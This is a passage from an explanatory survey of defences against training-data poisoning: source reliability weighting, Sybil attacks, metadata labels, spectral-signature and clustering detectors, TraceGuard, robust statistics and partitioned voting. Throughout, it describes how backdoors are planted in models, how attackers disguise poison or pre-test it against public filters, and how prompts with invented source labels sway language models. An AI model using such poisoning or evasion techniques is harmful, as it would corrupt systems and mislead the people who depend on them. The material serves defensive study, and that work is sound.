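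Multiplication is risky when the scores themselves are poor. With random values for $v$ and $r$, the error was up to 85% higher than with $q$ alone, and the scores began to help only when their correlation with true quality reached about 0.5. Zahn and colleagues therefore recommend a blend, in which $q$ and the product of $v$ and $r$ each determine half of the weight. They also built a version that first checks whether the two halves agree, and ignores the credentials if they don't. They tested both versions against attackers who controlled 30% of the data:

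| Attack | No defence | $q$ alone | Blend | Blend with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 29.1% | 9.3% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Wrong labels, faked credentials | 29.1% | 9.3% | 20.5% | 9.3% |
| Disguised wrong labels | 26.1% | 9.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Disguised wrong labels, faked credentials | 26.1% | 9.0% | 15.4% | 9.0% |

Faked credentials made the blend more than twice as bad as using no credentials. The check repaired this, but only by falling back on $q$, which is not always safe. On a forest-cover dataset, $q$ alone produced an error of 34.1%, against 29.3% with no defence. The evidence is also limited because Zahn and colleagues simulated all the credentials, their largest dataset had 32,561 items, and they didn't test backdoors.

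New contributors start with an $r$ between 0.3 and 0.5, so an honest beginner has less influence than an established contributor whose data is no better. Zahn and colleagues suggest keeping $r$ at 0.4 or above for everyone's first ten contributions. With an $r$ of 0.4, a beginner with no outside verification might have a $v$ of 0.25 and a combined score of 0.10, compared with 0.64 for the established contributor. That may be tolerable for a real beginner, but one person could open seven such accounts, which together would outweigh the established contributor.

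### One attacker, many sources

Douceur (2002) named this problem in *The Sybil Attack* and showed that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, a large network can't prevent the attack under realistic assumptions. The network could require every participant to solve a puzzle that takes a computer an hour, but someone with a hundred computers could still pose as a hundred people. If the participants don't all have to solve their puzzles at the same time, a single computer can solve several in turn and pose as several people.

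How much the extra accounts help depends on the weighting rule. If every account has an equal say, each new one adds influence. Konstantinov and Lampert's formula is less exposed. Suppose a source with weight $a$ and $m$ items splits into $k$ equal accounts with the same discrepancy. Its contribution under the square root goes from $a^2/m$ to

$$k \times \frac{(a/k)^2}{m/k} = \frac{a^2}{m}$$

which is the same, so splitting gains nothing. The attacker has to supply more data, and that data has to resemble the reference set.

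An attacker can also build a good reputation and then exploit it. After 1,000 accurate contributions and ten poisoned ones, a source's record is still 99% accurate. Something similar happened to XZ Utils, a widely used compression library, where a contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the maintainers' trust before adding a backdoor in 2024. Buying a reputation is quicker. The expired domains that Carlini and colleagues examined could have come with years of good behaviour by their previous owners. A defender can give recent behaviour more weight, but this also penalises an honest source that has one bad week.

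Defenders have three main replies. One is to make accounts harder to create, for example by charging a fee or asking for a phone number. A thousand accounts at $5 each would cost $5,000, which would deter a prankster but not a company that wanted chatbots to recommend its products. Such rules also exclude people who can't pay or who would be in danger if they gave their names.

Another reply is to cap the influence of any one source. If no website can have more than 0.1% of the total weight, an attacker needs at least ten to reach 1%. But a cap gives attackers a reason to split their data across many identities, so it works only if identities are hard to create. It also limits the influence of large, careful sources such as Wikipedia.

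The remaining reply is to look for accounts that act together. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, studied systems in which many participants propose changes to a shared model. Honest participants propose different changes because their data differ, while accounts controlled by one attacker propose similar ones. They therefore gave less weight to participants whose proposals were unusually alike. An attacker can respond by varying the proposals, and honest participants with similar data may wrongly lose influence.

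### Letting a language model learn whom to trust

Instead of calculating weights, a developer can label each document with its source during training and leave the model to learn which labels go with reliable text.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model could learn to give more weight to reliable sources. They trained a model on statements linking made-up names to famous people, along with questions and answers about the same names. They marked statements that agreed with the answers with one random string, or tag, and statements that contradicted the answers with another. In a second round of training, the model saw new statements under both tags, with no answers to check them against. It absorbed more of the statements with the reliable tag. The effect was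 small but held up over 20 runs.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found that when the tag matched the truth 95% of the time, the model absorbed false statements under the reliable tag more than true statements under the unreliable one. An attacker who takes over a source the model has learned to rely on could therefore have more influence than they would through an unlabelled document. All of these results come from artificial data, and on one test the model absorbed statements under a new tag better than those under the reliable one, which the researchers couldn't explain.

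Labels can also reduce the harm from useless text. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that, in experiments with synthetic facts, junk data cut the amount of knowledge a model stored by a factor of 20. When every useful passage began with a special marker, much as a Wikipedia article might begin with the site's address, the factor fell to 2, even though the model was given no explanation of the marker.

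Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried this with real web pages. They put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest, so that the finished model would also work without labels. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average test score of an ordinary one with 33% less data. But the result was just as good when they replaced each domain name with a random string. The model can't have benefited from recognising "wikipedia.org", so it must have learned something from which documents were grouped together. It may have learned which groups were useful, which would be a form of source weighting, or it may only have organised the text better, regardless of quality. Gao and colleagues leave the question open, and they didn't test poisoned data.

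Their labels also changed how the finished model behaved. It scored 60.9% on a test of common sense when the address of a trivia site came before the questions, and 53.6% when the address was that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Invented addresses worked too, so someone who writes the prompt can make the model treat text as if it came from a source that had no part in it. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in experiments with artificial languages, that models trained with labels did worse than models trained without them when the prompt was short and gave little information.

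Telling a model in words that a source is bad doesn't seem to be enough. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that made false claims and carried explicit warnings that the claims were false. The models still showed belief in the claims 88.6% of the time on average. The belief also persisted when the documents appeared to come from an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. The LessWrong user gabeorosan later reported informal experiments in which a plain denial did little, but belief fell considerably when the text named a known fiction author or quoted a credible expert who rejected the claim.

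These results may differ because Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model had many chances to learn that a tag predicted which statements would prove useful, while the models in Mayne and colleagues' study had only the warning. If so, labels will help most when a source's record appears repeatedly in the training data, and least when the source is new.

### Judging sources at answer time

Models that look things up also have to weigh sources as they answer, and planted pages can mislead them. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) compared 13 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) and found that they preferred claims from institutions, such as governments and newspapers. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse that preference. Truth discovery has the same weakness when claims are copied. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), a test of media literacy, no model kept untrustworthy sources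 from influencing its summaries.

Models also differ in how they use an explicit reliability figure. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a source suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and the prompt described that source as 20%, 50% or 90% reliable. A Gemma model followed the wrong answer 1.3% of the time at 20% reliability and 58.6% of the time at 90%. A Qwen model followed it between 26% and 28% of the time at all three levels. Gemma's response may be reasonable, since it makes sense to give weight to a source that is right nine times out of ten. But in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards the answer of a source that the prompt described as 0% reliable, when they should have ruled that answer out.

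It is unclear where models get their preferences. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) counted how often news outlets appeared alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in several likely training datasets, but the counts didn't match the models' rankings. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models that process images have built-in associations between news brands and credibility, and warns that someone could exploit these to make dubious content look respectable.

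A single rating per source may be too crude, because an outlet can be excellent on election results and unreliable on nutrition. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) discusses a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that treats this as a core limitation of overall ratings. The benchmark also separates models that misjudge a source from models that judge it correctly but fail to act on the judgement, and better records would help only with the first problem.

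### When the source becomes a shortcut

A model can also rely on the source too much. Suppose two hospitals send clinical notes to train a model that detects drug abuse, and one of them has selected patients with drug problems. The model can do well by recognising that hospital's notes, perhaps from an acronym its doctors use, without learning much about drugs. If the hospital then starts sending notes on ordinary patients, the model will wrongly detect drug abuse in them. Removing the hospital's name wouldn't prevent this.

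*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how poorly models perform when the relationship between source and label changes. In the training data, positive cases were about four times as common in one source as in the other, and the test data reversed this. Accuracy on the combination of source and label that the model handled worst averaged 0.57 across three datasets. It was only 0.37 when the task was to predict deaths from hospital notes.

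Tan and colleagues got the best results from the simplest remedy, which was to balance the training data so that positive cases were equally common in both sources. The average rose to 0.64 when they repeated some items to balance the data and to 0.65 when they discarded some instead. More elaborate training methods reached between 0.56 and 0.62.

Reliability weights could strengthen the shortcut. If the hospital that selected its patients also keeps the most accurate records, giving it more weight reinforces the misleading link between that hospital and drug abuse. An attacker who controlled a source might create such a link on purpose, using only correct labels. Balancing the labels within each source before weighting it should help, provided the developer knows which link to look for. But Tan and colleagues tested only two sources at a time, and they warn that with hundreds of categories,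 many of them rare, the rarest one limits how much data is left after balancing.

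## The case for screening out suspicious data

A source weight applies to everything a source supplies, so it can't separate 250 poisoned items from the million good ones that came with them. Screening examines individual items, usually by anomaly detection, which flags those that differ measurably from the rest so that the developer can discard or inspect them.

Developers can screen data without cooperation from its sources. Nobody has to sign a page, keep a log or reveal who wrote a comment, so developers can screen even text whose author will never be known. Screening may also catch poison from a source with an excellent record, such as a respected domain that recently changed hands. If developers screen before training, they may avoid having to repeat a training run that cost millions of dollars because they discovered poison afterwards.

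### Measuring the harm an item does

The most direct test is to see whether an item makes the model worse. Nelson and colleagues proposed this in their spam filter paper under the name Reject on Negative Impact. It works like this:

1. Train the filter on a sample of mail and measure its accuracy on other mail whose labels are known.
2. Add the message in question, train again, and measure the accuracy again.
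3. Discard the message if the accuracy has fallen by more than a set threshold.

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) explains that the defender sets the threshold based on the average harm done by items in the training set. The method assumes that each poisoned item does noticeable harm by itself, which is plausible for the very long attack messages described earlier. Nelson and colleagues found that the method stopped some of their attacks.

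An attacker can spread the harm across more items. Suppose items are rejected if they lower accuracy by at least 0.1 percentage points, and each of 200 poisoned items lowers it by 0.05. Every item passes, but if their effects add up, together they lower accuracy by 10 points. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* describes a variant of this test that measures only the effect on the one item the attacker wants misclassified. It warns that poisoned items that work only in combination may evade this variant too. The defender would also need to know the target.

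Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, consider such tests unsuitable for backdoors in neural networks, because the test data lacks the trigger and the defender has to retrain the network for every item. If each retraining took a minute, testing a million items would take almost two years.

### Finding the direction that gives poison away

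Before a neural network produces an answer, it turns each input into a long list of numbers, or vector, which represents the features it has learned to use. Two pictures that look alike to a person may have very different vectors if the network relies on a small mark that only one of them carries. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this to find poisoned images:

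1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Collect the vectors of every item with a given label, such as "bird".
3. Centre them by subtracting their average from each one.
4. Find the direction in which the centred vectors vary most.
5. Score each item by the square of its distance along that direction, and remove the items with the highest scores.
6. Do the same for the other labels, then train a new network on what remains.

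The defender has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned items, and the method removes one and a half times that many from each class.

It works because a group of poisoned items with a different average stretches the class in one direction. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class and $\Delta$ the distance between the average poisoned vector and the average honest one. Mixing the two groups adds

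$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$$

to the variance along the line between the two averages. If this is large enough, the direction of greatest variation lies close to that line, and the poisoned items are far out along it. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate nearly all the poison from nearly all the honest data when

$$\Delta^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is a limit on how much either group varies in any direction. With 5% poison, the averages must be about 11$\sigma$ apart. With 0.1% they must be about 77$\sigma$ apart. The method may still work when the groups are closer than this, but the proof no longer guarantees it, and rare poison has to stand out much more than common poison.

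Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added a small mark, such as a single coloured pixel, to images from one class and labelled them as another. With 500 poisoned images, the method left at most 7 in the training data. With 250, it left none in four of the eight attacks in their main results and 57 in the worst case. Even in that case, retraining reduced the share of marked images misclassified as the attacker wanted from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network that had never seen poison. Fewer poisoned images escaped when the first network had learned the backdoor well, which makes sense because the method relies on traces of that learning. The method failed when they applied it to raw pixels.

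The method also removes honest images. With a limit of 250, it removes 375 images from each class, so at least 3,500 of the 50,000 honest images are lost. But accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed.

Researchers still use the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for example, applies it to models that process computer code. It relies on the network having learned the backdoor and on the poisoned vectors then standing apart from the rest, but some attackers can keep those vectors from standing apart. In most of the tests in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the method found no poisoned images.

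### Splitting each class in two

Chen and colleagues start from the same kind of vector but look for groups instead of a direction. Their example is a stop sign with a sticker, which the attacker has labelled as a speed limit sign. A poisoned network gives this picture the same label as a real speed limit sign but for a different reason, so the two pictures should have different vectors. The method trains a network on the suspect data, takes the vectors from the last layer before the output, and compresses each one to ten numbers. K-means, a standard algorithm, then divides the items with each label into two clusters.

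Since k-means always produces two clusters, even in clean data, the defender has to decide whether one of them is poison. A quick way is to compare their sizes. In the experiments, clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, while poisoned classes split according to the amount of poison. A slower but more reliable way is to train a new network without one of the clusters and then have it classify the items in that cluster. If it classifies most of the images labeled as speed limit signs as stop signs, those images are probably poison.

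On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from honest items with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs with 15% or 33% poison, or on film reviews with 10%.

The method assumes that the poison forms its own cluster and makes up less than half of the class. These poison rates were also very high. If only one item in 10,000 were poisoned, k-means would probably split the class by some natural difference, such as day and night photographs, and group the poison with one side. Subtle triggers are also a problem. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the vectors don't separate well when the trigger is a single pixel.

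Both spectral signatures and clustering need a network that has already trained on the suspect data, which reduces the advantage of screening early. A developer can use a smaller network or one that someone else trained, but the poison may not stand out in a network that never learned the backdoor.

### Judging quality

For web text, developers mostly rely on quality classifiers. A developer collects examples of text worth learning from, such as encyclopaedia articles, and a sample of ordinary web pages, then trains a small program to tell them apart. The program scores every page in the crawl, and the developer keeps those above some threshold. Image datasets are filtered similarly. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes how the makers of LAION kept only images that matched their captions well enough according to CLIP,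 a model that compares pictures with text. One standard recipe in DataComp, a benchmark for such filters, keeps the best-matching 30%.

A language model can also screen data. The developer writes instructions about what to look for, gives the model one item at a time, and removes the items it rejects. This is more flexible than a classifier because the developer can ask about anything that can be put into words, such as whether an answer contradicts the question. It is also expensive, since screening ten billion documents of 1,000 tokens each means processing 10 trillion tokens. Developers can reduce the cost by having a large model grade a sample and training a small classifier to predict those grades.

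Both approaches rely on the poisoned data being badly written, obviously false or inconsistent with whatever accompanies it. A fluent comment expressing a preference for Citroën over Renault has none of these flaws. A judge also has to read what the attacker wrote, which may include instructions addressed to the judge.

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested VDC, a filter for images paired with text. It uses a model trained on both to check whether each image matches its text. Over 19 attack setups, VDC removed an average of 46.9% of the poisoned data and 23.0% of the honest data. It caught 98.4% of the poisoned data when the attacker had added a visible patch to the images, but none when the attacker used MP-Nav, which relies on plausible pairs of images and text.

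### What poison has to have in common

Li and colleagues argue that these filters look for the wrong thing. A poisoned item doesn't have to look odd, so an attacker can polish away whatever a filter measures. But a few hundred items can change a model trained on 100,000 only if they push it in the same direction, and for that they must share something, such as a phrase or a link between two concepts. TraceGuard, their filter for image-text data, looks for signs of this sharing across the dataset:

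1. Turn every image and text into vectors with CLIP, so that there is no need to train the new model first.
2. Calculate six measures for each pair. One asks whether images similar to this one also have similar text. Another counts how often a phrase from its text appears in the dataset.
3. Use the measures to rank the dataset in five ways, and count how many rankings put each pair in their top 10%.
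4. Look for a cutoff that separates pairs with high counts from the rest.
5. Adjust the selection, for example by adding other pairs that contain a phrase common among the suspects but rare elsewhere, and then remove it.

The defender doesn't have to know the type of attack or the poison rate. Li and colleagues compared the results with those of three other filters, averaged over the 19 attack setups:

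| Filter | What it checks | Poison removed | Honest data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect-CLIP | Whether similar items are nearby | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| CLIPScore | Whether the text matches the image | 36.5% | 4.6% |
| VDC | The same, with a model as judge | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| TraceGuard | Signs of a shared pattern | 98.4% | 5.4% |

When models were trained on data filtered by TraceGuard, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 setups. Against an attack called BadCLIP++, TraceGuard reduced the success rate to 4.2%, while removing the same number of items at random left it at 88.8%.

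TraceGuard's results were less consistent outside the main tests. It had caught all the BadCLIP++ poison at a poison rate of about 0.3%. When Li and colleagues resampled the data to vary the rate, the filter removed 10% of the data each time but missed all the poison at each of the four rates they tried between zero and 5%. Switching to a slightly different version of CLIP also cut detection of this attack from 100% to 1%. The filter removed clean data too, including between 5% and 10% of three datasets that contained no poison, and 20% of a mixture of datasets.

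Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the filter worked and changed their poisoned data to avoid it. One disguise reduced detection of BadCLIP++ to 1%, but it also reduced the attack's success against an undefended model from 87% to 8%. This supports their argument that hiding the shared pattern weakens the attack. Text-Guided Backdoor is a counterexample, because disguising it cut detection from 100% to about 13% without weakening the attack on average.

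### Learning from known poison

A developer who has examples of poisoned data can train a detector to recognise more of it. Gupta and Passerone did this for images, in a study that used 176,200 of them. They used ImageBind, an existing model, to turn each image into a vector, then trained simple classifiers to separate normal images from ones they had altered to fool an image recogniser. Their best detector, a support vector machine, was trained on as few as 100 images and classified the other 900 in the set without error. It also did better than the alternatives on much larger collections, including photographs of faces, that it had not been trained on.

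The detectors did worse on images altered by a subtler method, C&W. Gupta and Passerone plan to combine several detectors, each trained on different attacks. This approach assumes that new poisoned data will resemble poisoned data the developer already has, but attackers have a strong incentive to make it different.

About half the images in the main tests were poisoned, which is common in research because it gives the detector plenty of both poisoned and clean images to learn from. Poisoned images make up a far smaller share of real datasets, and this difference greatly affects how a detection rate should be interpreted.

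### One flag in 100,000

Take a filter that catches 99% of poisoned items and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. On a test set with 1,000 of each, it flags 990 poisoned items and 10 honest ones, so 99% of its flags are correct. Now use it on 10 billion documents, of which 1,000 are poisoned. It still catches 990 and lets 10 through. But 1% of the honest documents is about 100 million, so the share of flagged documents that are really poisoned is

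$$\frac{990}{990 + 99{,}999{,}990} \approx \frac{1}{101{,}000}$$

The filter is as good as before, but only about one in 100,000 of its flags is correct. For half its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 10 million honest documents.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the developer does with the flags. People can't check every flagged document. At 30 seconds each, 100 million documents would take about 830,000 hours, or more than 400 years of full-time work for one person. A flag also isn't good evidence against whoever wrote the document. But a developer who only wants to remove poisoned data doesn't have to be right about each document. One who already discards 70% of a crawl for quality may lose little by discarding another 1%, although some groups of writers can lose more of their work than others.

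A second filter can narrow the list. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, both filters will flag about 1 million honest documents and 980 poisoned ones, so about one flag in 1,000 will be correct. But 20 poisoned documents will get through instead of 10. Real filters often make the same mistakes, since they all tend to flag unusual documents, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

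### How much harder it makes an attack

A filter that misses some poison can still make an attack much more expensive. Suppose it catches a share $c$ of poisoned items, and the attack works only if $k$ of them reach the training data. An attacker who places $n$ items can expect $n(1-c)$ to survive, and therefore has to place

$$n = \frac{k}{1-c}$$

A filter that catches a fraction $c$ of malicious items multiplies the number an attacker must place by $1/(1-c)$. If 250 surviving items were enough, the attacker would have to place 500 to get past a filter that catches half of them, 2,500 if it catches 90%, and 25,000 if it catches 99%. For each extra item, the attacker has to post another comment or host another page, which gives moderators another chance to notice. Large numbers also make the other protections more useful, because it is hard to spread 25,000 items across a handful of accounts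 without giving one of them a strange record.

Combining filters is more effective when they miss different items. Two filters that each catch 90% of poisoned items would together let through 1% if their misses were independent, so an attacker would have to place 100 times as many items to get the same number through as with no filtering. If the same items evade both filters, the second adds no protection.

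This formula should use the detection rate for the attack that the attacker actually chooses. TraceGuard's average of 98.4% would multiply the attacker's work by more than 60. Its lowest rate in the main tests, 90%, gives a factor of 10, and its 13% for the disguised Text-Guided Backdoor gives about 1.15. The multiplier also gives no protection if the attacker has placed far more poison than necessary. TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poison in the ToxicTextCLIP attack, yet the attack succeeded 94.0% of the time afterwards, compared with 93.1% before.

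An attacker who has a copy of the filter can reduce the multiplier almost to 1 by testing each item in advance and publishing only those that pass. Developers who use public filters make this easy. A private filter is harder to test against, but outside researchers can't check how well it works.

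## The case for limiting what any piece of data can do

Since no filter catches everything, some defenders assume that a little poisoned data will always get in, and try to build a learner that it can't sway. Taking the median of the ten reports works this way, and doesn't require identifying the liar.

Defences of this kind can come with a robustness certificate, which screening rarely offers. The certificate is a proof that an output can't change unless the attacker poisons more than a stated number of items. It covers every attack within that number, including those nobody has invented yet, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. Testing a filter against known attacks shows only how well it handles those attacks. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, point out that many defences looked strong until someone designed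 an attack specifically against them.

### How much harm a share of bad data can do

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed a simple model of contaminated data. Most items come from the distribution $P$ that the statistician wants to learn about, but a share $\varepsilon$ comes from some other distribution $N$, which could be anything:

$$(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon N$$

In this model, the bad data doesn't depend on which honest items were sampled. Later researchers often assume a stronger attacker, who inspects all the data and replaces a share $\varepsilon$ of it with whatever they choose.

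The breakdown point of a method is the share of the data an attacker must control to move the result as far as they like. It is zero for the mean and one half for the median. An attacker who controls less than that can still shift the result somewhat. If the honest reports follow a bell curve and 10% of all reports are false and very high, the median lies where 5/9 of the honest reports are below it, about 0.14 standard deviations too high.

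Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, found a similar limit for systems that sort items into two classes. To guarantee an error rate below $e$ in each class, the learner needs a poison rate below

$$\frac{e}{1+e}$$

If about 9.1% of a spam filter's training data is poisoned, its error rate can't be guaranteed to stay below 10%. Suppose an office receives 1,000 legitimate messages, of which 900 are routine and 100 are invoices, and an attacker adds 100 lottery messages labelled as legitimate. In a second office, the 1,000 legitimate messages are 900 routine ones and 100 about lotteries, while invoices are spam, and the attacker adds 100 invoices labelled as legitimate. Both offices now have the same 1,100 messages labelled as legitimate. If the attacker does the same to the spam, the two sets of training data are identical, so any rule the filter learns from them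 will misjudge a tenth of the legitimate mail or a tenth of the spam in at least one office. The attacker supplied 100 of the 1,100 messages under each label, or 9.1%.

More data or faster computers can't overcome this limit. Random mistakes are much easier to handle. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), many learning methods can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy when labels are wrong at random, as long as fewer than half are wrong.

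Kearns and Li also found that learners tolerate much less poisoned data when they train on examples of only one class. If the rule to be learned requires some combination of $n$ possible features, the tolerable poison rate is below $e/(n-1)$, where $e$ is the target error. With 101 features and a target error of 10%, that limit is 0.1%. Detectors that learn only from normal readings, like those in the industrial plants described earlier, may be vulnerable for a similar reason.

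### Why medians weaken in high dimensions

For each batch of data, the training program calculates a change to the model's parameters from each item and applies the average of these changes. A robust average would therefore be useful, but each change may consist of millions of numbers.

If the median of each number is taken separately, which is the obvious approach, small errors in the $d$ medians can add up to a distance about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the error in one. With 10,000 numbers per item, the error of 0.14 standard deviations in the earlier example can grow to 14 standard deviations.

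Discarding the items furthest from the centre doesn't reliably remove poisoned items. If each item consists of 10,000 independent numbers, a typical clean item is about 100 standard deviations from the true centre, because many small deviations add up. A poisoned item in which every number is one standard deviation too high is also 100 away, and none of its numbers looks odd.

The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the items, can also have an error that grows with $\sqrt{d}$. The Tukey median avoids this, but *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions* (2021) notes that the time needed to compute it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. According to *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (2018), until 2016 every known method fast enough to use could tolerate only a negligible share of bad data.

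Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, found a way out, at about the same time as another group. They noticed that a few poisoned items can move the average a long way only if they pull in roughly the same direction, and that in this direction they stand out. In the example, the honest items have a variance of 1 along the line towards the poison, while the poisoned items are all 100 standard deviations out. Together they produce a variance of about 900. The filtering algorithm uses this as follows:

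1. Find the direction in which the data varies most.
2. If the variance there is about what honest data would produce, return the average of all the remaining items.
3. Otherwise, remove items that are far out in that direction and go back to the first step.

Tran and colleagues' spectral signatures method uses much the same test, but to find poison. Diakonikolas and colleagues only need to protect the average, so their algorithm can leave poison in the data. Any poison that remains doesn't increase the data's spread much in any direction, so it can't have moved the average far. For data that follows a bell curve, the error in the average is nearly proportional to $\varepsilon$, however many dimensions there are.

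The algorithm needs some assumption about how honest data varies to determine when to stop. It can also remove many honest items when the outliers form several clusters, as *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions* shows with an example. Speed is now less of a problem. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) reports that the original algorithm's running time grew with the square of the number of dimensions, while newer methods take time roughly proportional to the number of dimensions.

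### When most of the data is bad

If half the data is bad, even the best method may be unable to tell which half. When five sources report 10 and five report 1,000, the reports don't show who is lying. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) shows that a learner can still use an approach called list-decodable learning, which returns a short list of answers, in this case 10 and 1,000, with a guarantee that at least one is close to the truth.

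If the honest share of the data, $\alpha$, is 20%, the attacker can invent four more groups that are each as large and as consistent as the honest one, so the list may need five answers. It doesn't have to be much longer, because bad data that resembles the honest data can shift an answer only slightly, and bad data that looks very different forms its own cluster.

When a learner returns a list of possible answers, a few verified items can be enough to choose the right one. Charikar and colleagues call this semi-verified learning. The number of verified items needed to choose among $m$ answers grows with $\log m$, so squaring the length of the list only doubles the number needed. A learner that needs a few verified items can also be turned into one that returns a list. If it needs three and 20% of the data is reliable, three items drawn at random will all be reliable about once in 125 draws.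 The learner can run on each of a few hundred draws, treating the items as verified, and one of the resulting answers will probably be good.

Short lists have a drawback, which is that even their best answer may be rather inaccurate. For bell-shaped data, no list whose length is limited to a power of $1/\alpha$ can guarantee an error much below $\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$ standard deviations. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, proved that a longer list can contain an answer within any chosen error $\eta$. Its length is about

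$$\exp\left(\frac{C\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\eta^2}\right)$$

where $C$ is a constant. The length doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, and they proved that no method can do substantially better.

The list can still be enormous. If $C$ were 1 and a quarter of the data were honest, limiting the error to half a standard deviation would require about 2,200 answers, and limiting it to a tenth would require about $10^{83}$. The result also applies only to bell-shaped data whose spread is known. But at moderate accuracy, the method could save a lot of checking. Ignoring constants again, around 30 verified items would be enough to choose among the 2,200 answers, even if each item contained thousands of numbers.

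*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) applies the same idea to crowds of people who rate or label things. It considers raters who each give yes-or-no verdicts on ten items. If the good raters make no mistakes, the method works as long as they make up more than 1 in 1,024 of the crowd. Ten verdicts can form 1,024 patterns. For any ten items, the correct pattern will be more common than 1 in 1,024, so at least one other pattern must be rarer than that, and the learner can rule it out. Combining such exclusions leaves few enough possibilities for a fixed number of verified answers to settle nearly all the items. With any fewer good raters, the others could make every pattern equally common. But even with enough good raters, the method would need a crowd of more than $10^{20}$ for 100 items with ten verdicts per rater.

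Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, propose a more practical approach, in which the learner asks several workers to label the same item. Suppose 80% of workers are dishonest and the rest are nearly always right. If clearly more than 80% agree on a label, some of them must be honest, so the learner can trust it. If the majority is smaller, the learner can ask a trusted expert and drop every worker who was wrong. Dishonest workers therefore have to give correct labels or risk being caught. The number of expert checks doesn't grow with the amount of data, but when 80% of workers are dishonest, the proof requires the rest to be wrong less than 1.25% of the time.

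### Voting among separately trained models

A guarantee about averages doesn't protect any particular answer, and one answer may be all the attacker wants to change. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, give a guarantee for each answer separately:

1. Compute a hash of each training item and use it to assign the item to one of $k$ groups.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
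3. Give every model the same question, and return the answer with the most votes.

The hash must depend only on the item itself, so that adding one item can't move others to different groups. The same group must also always produce the same model, so Levine and Feizi sort each group's items and fix the random numbers used in training.

The proof is short. A poisoned item goes into one group and can affect only the model trained on that group. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the leading answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the result survives about

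$$\frac{n_1 - n_2}{2}$$

poisoned items. With 50 models and a vote of 40 to 10, this is 15. Fifteen switched votes would produce a tie at 25 each, so the exact figure is 15 if the rule for ties favours the original answer and 14 if it doesn't. Editing an existing item counts as two changes, because it removes one item and adds another, possibly in a different group. The same vote would therefore survive only about seven edits.

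Larger guarantees need many more models. For an answer to survive 250 poisoned items, about the number that planted a backdoor in language models in a 2025 experiment, it must lead by 500 votes. That takes 500 models if they all agree, or 834 if the vote splits 80% to 20%. With 500 models, each would learn from only 0.2% of the data, which makes it less accurate, especially on rare cases.

Levine and Feizi tested this trade-off on three sets of images. The last column gives the number of additions or deletions at which half the test images were still both correctly classified and certified:

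| Images | Models | Accuracy without attack | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Digits are easy enough to classify that 3,000 weak models, each right only about half the time, can reach 93.4% accuracy by voting. On the harder images, splitting the data further made the models so much worse that the certificates shrank. Nine poisoned items out of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 is a poison rate of 0.018%.

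The guarantees are much larger if the defender can trust the images and only the labels are in doubt. Every model can then learn visual features from all the images, and only the labels have to be divided into groups. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 models, this version tolerated 392 changed labels, with an accuracy of 89.0%.

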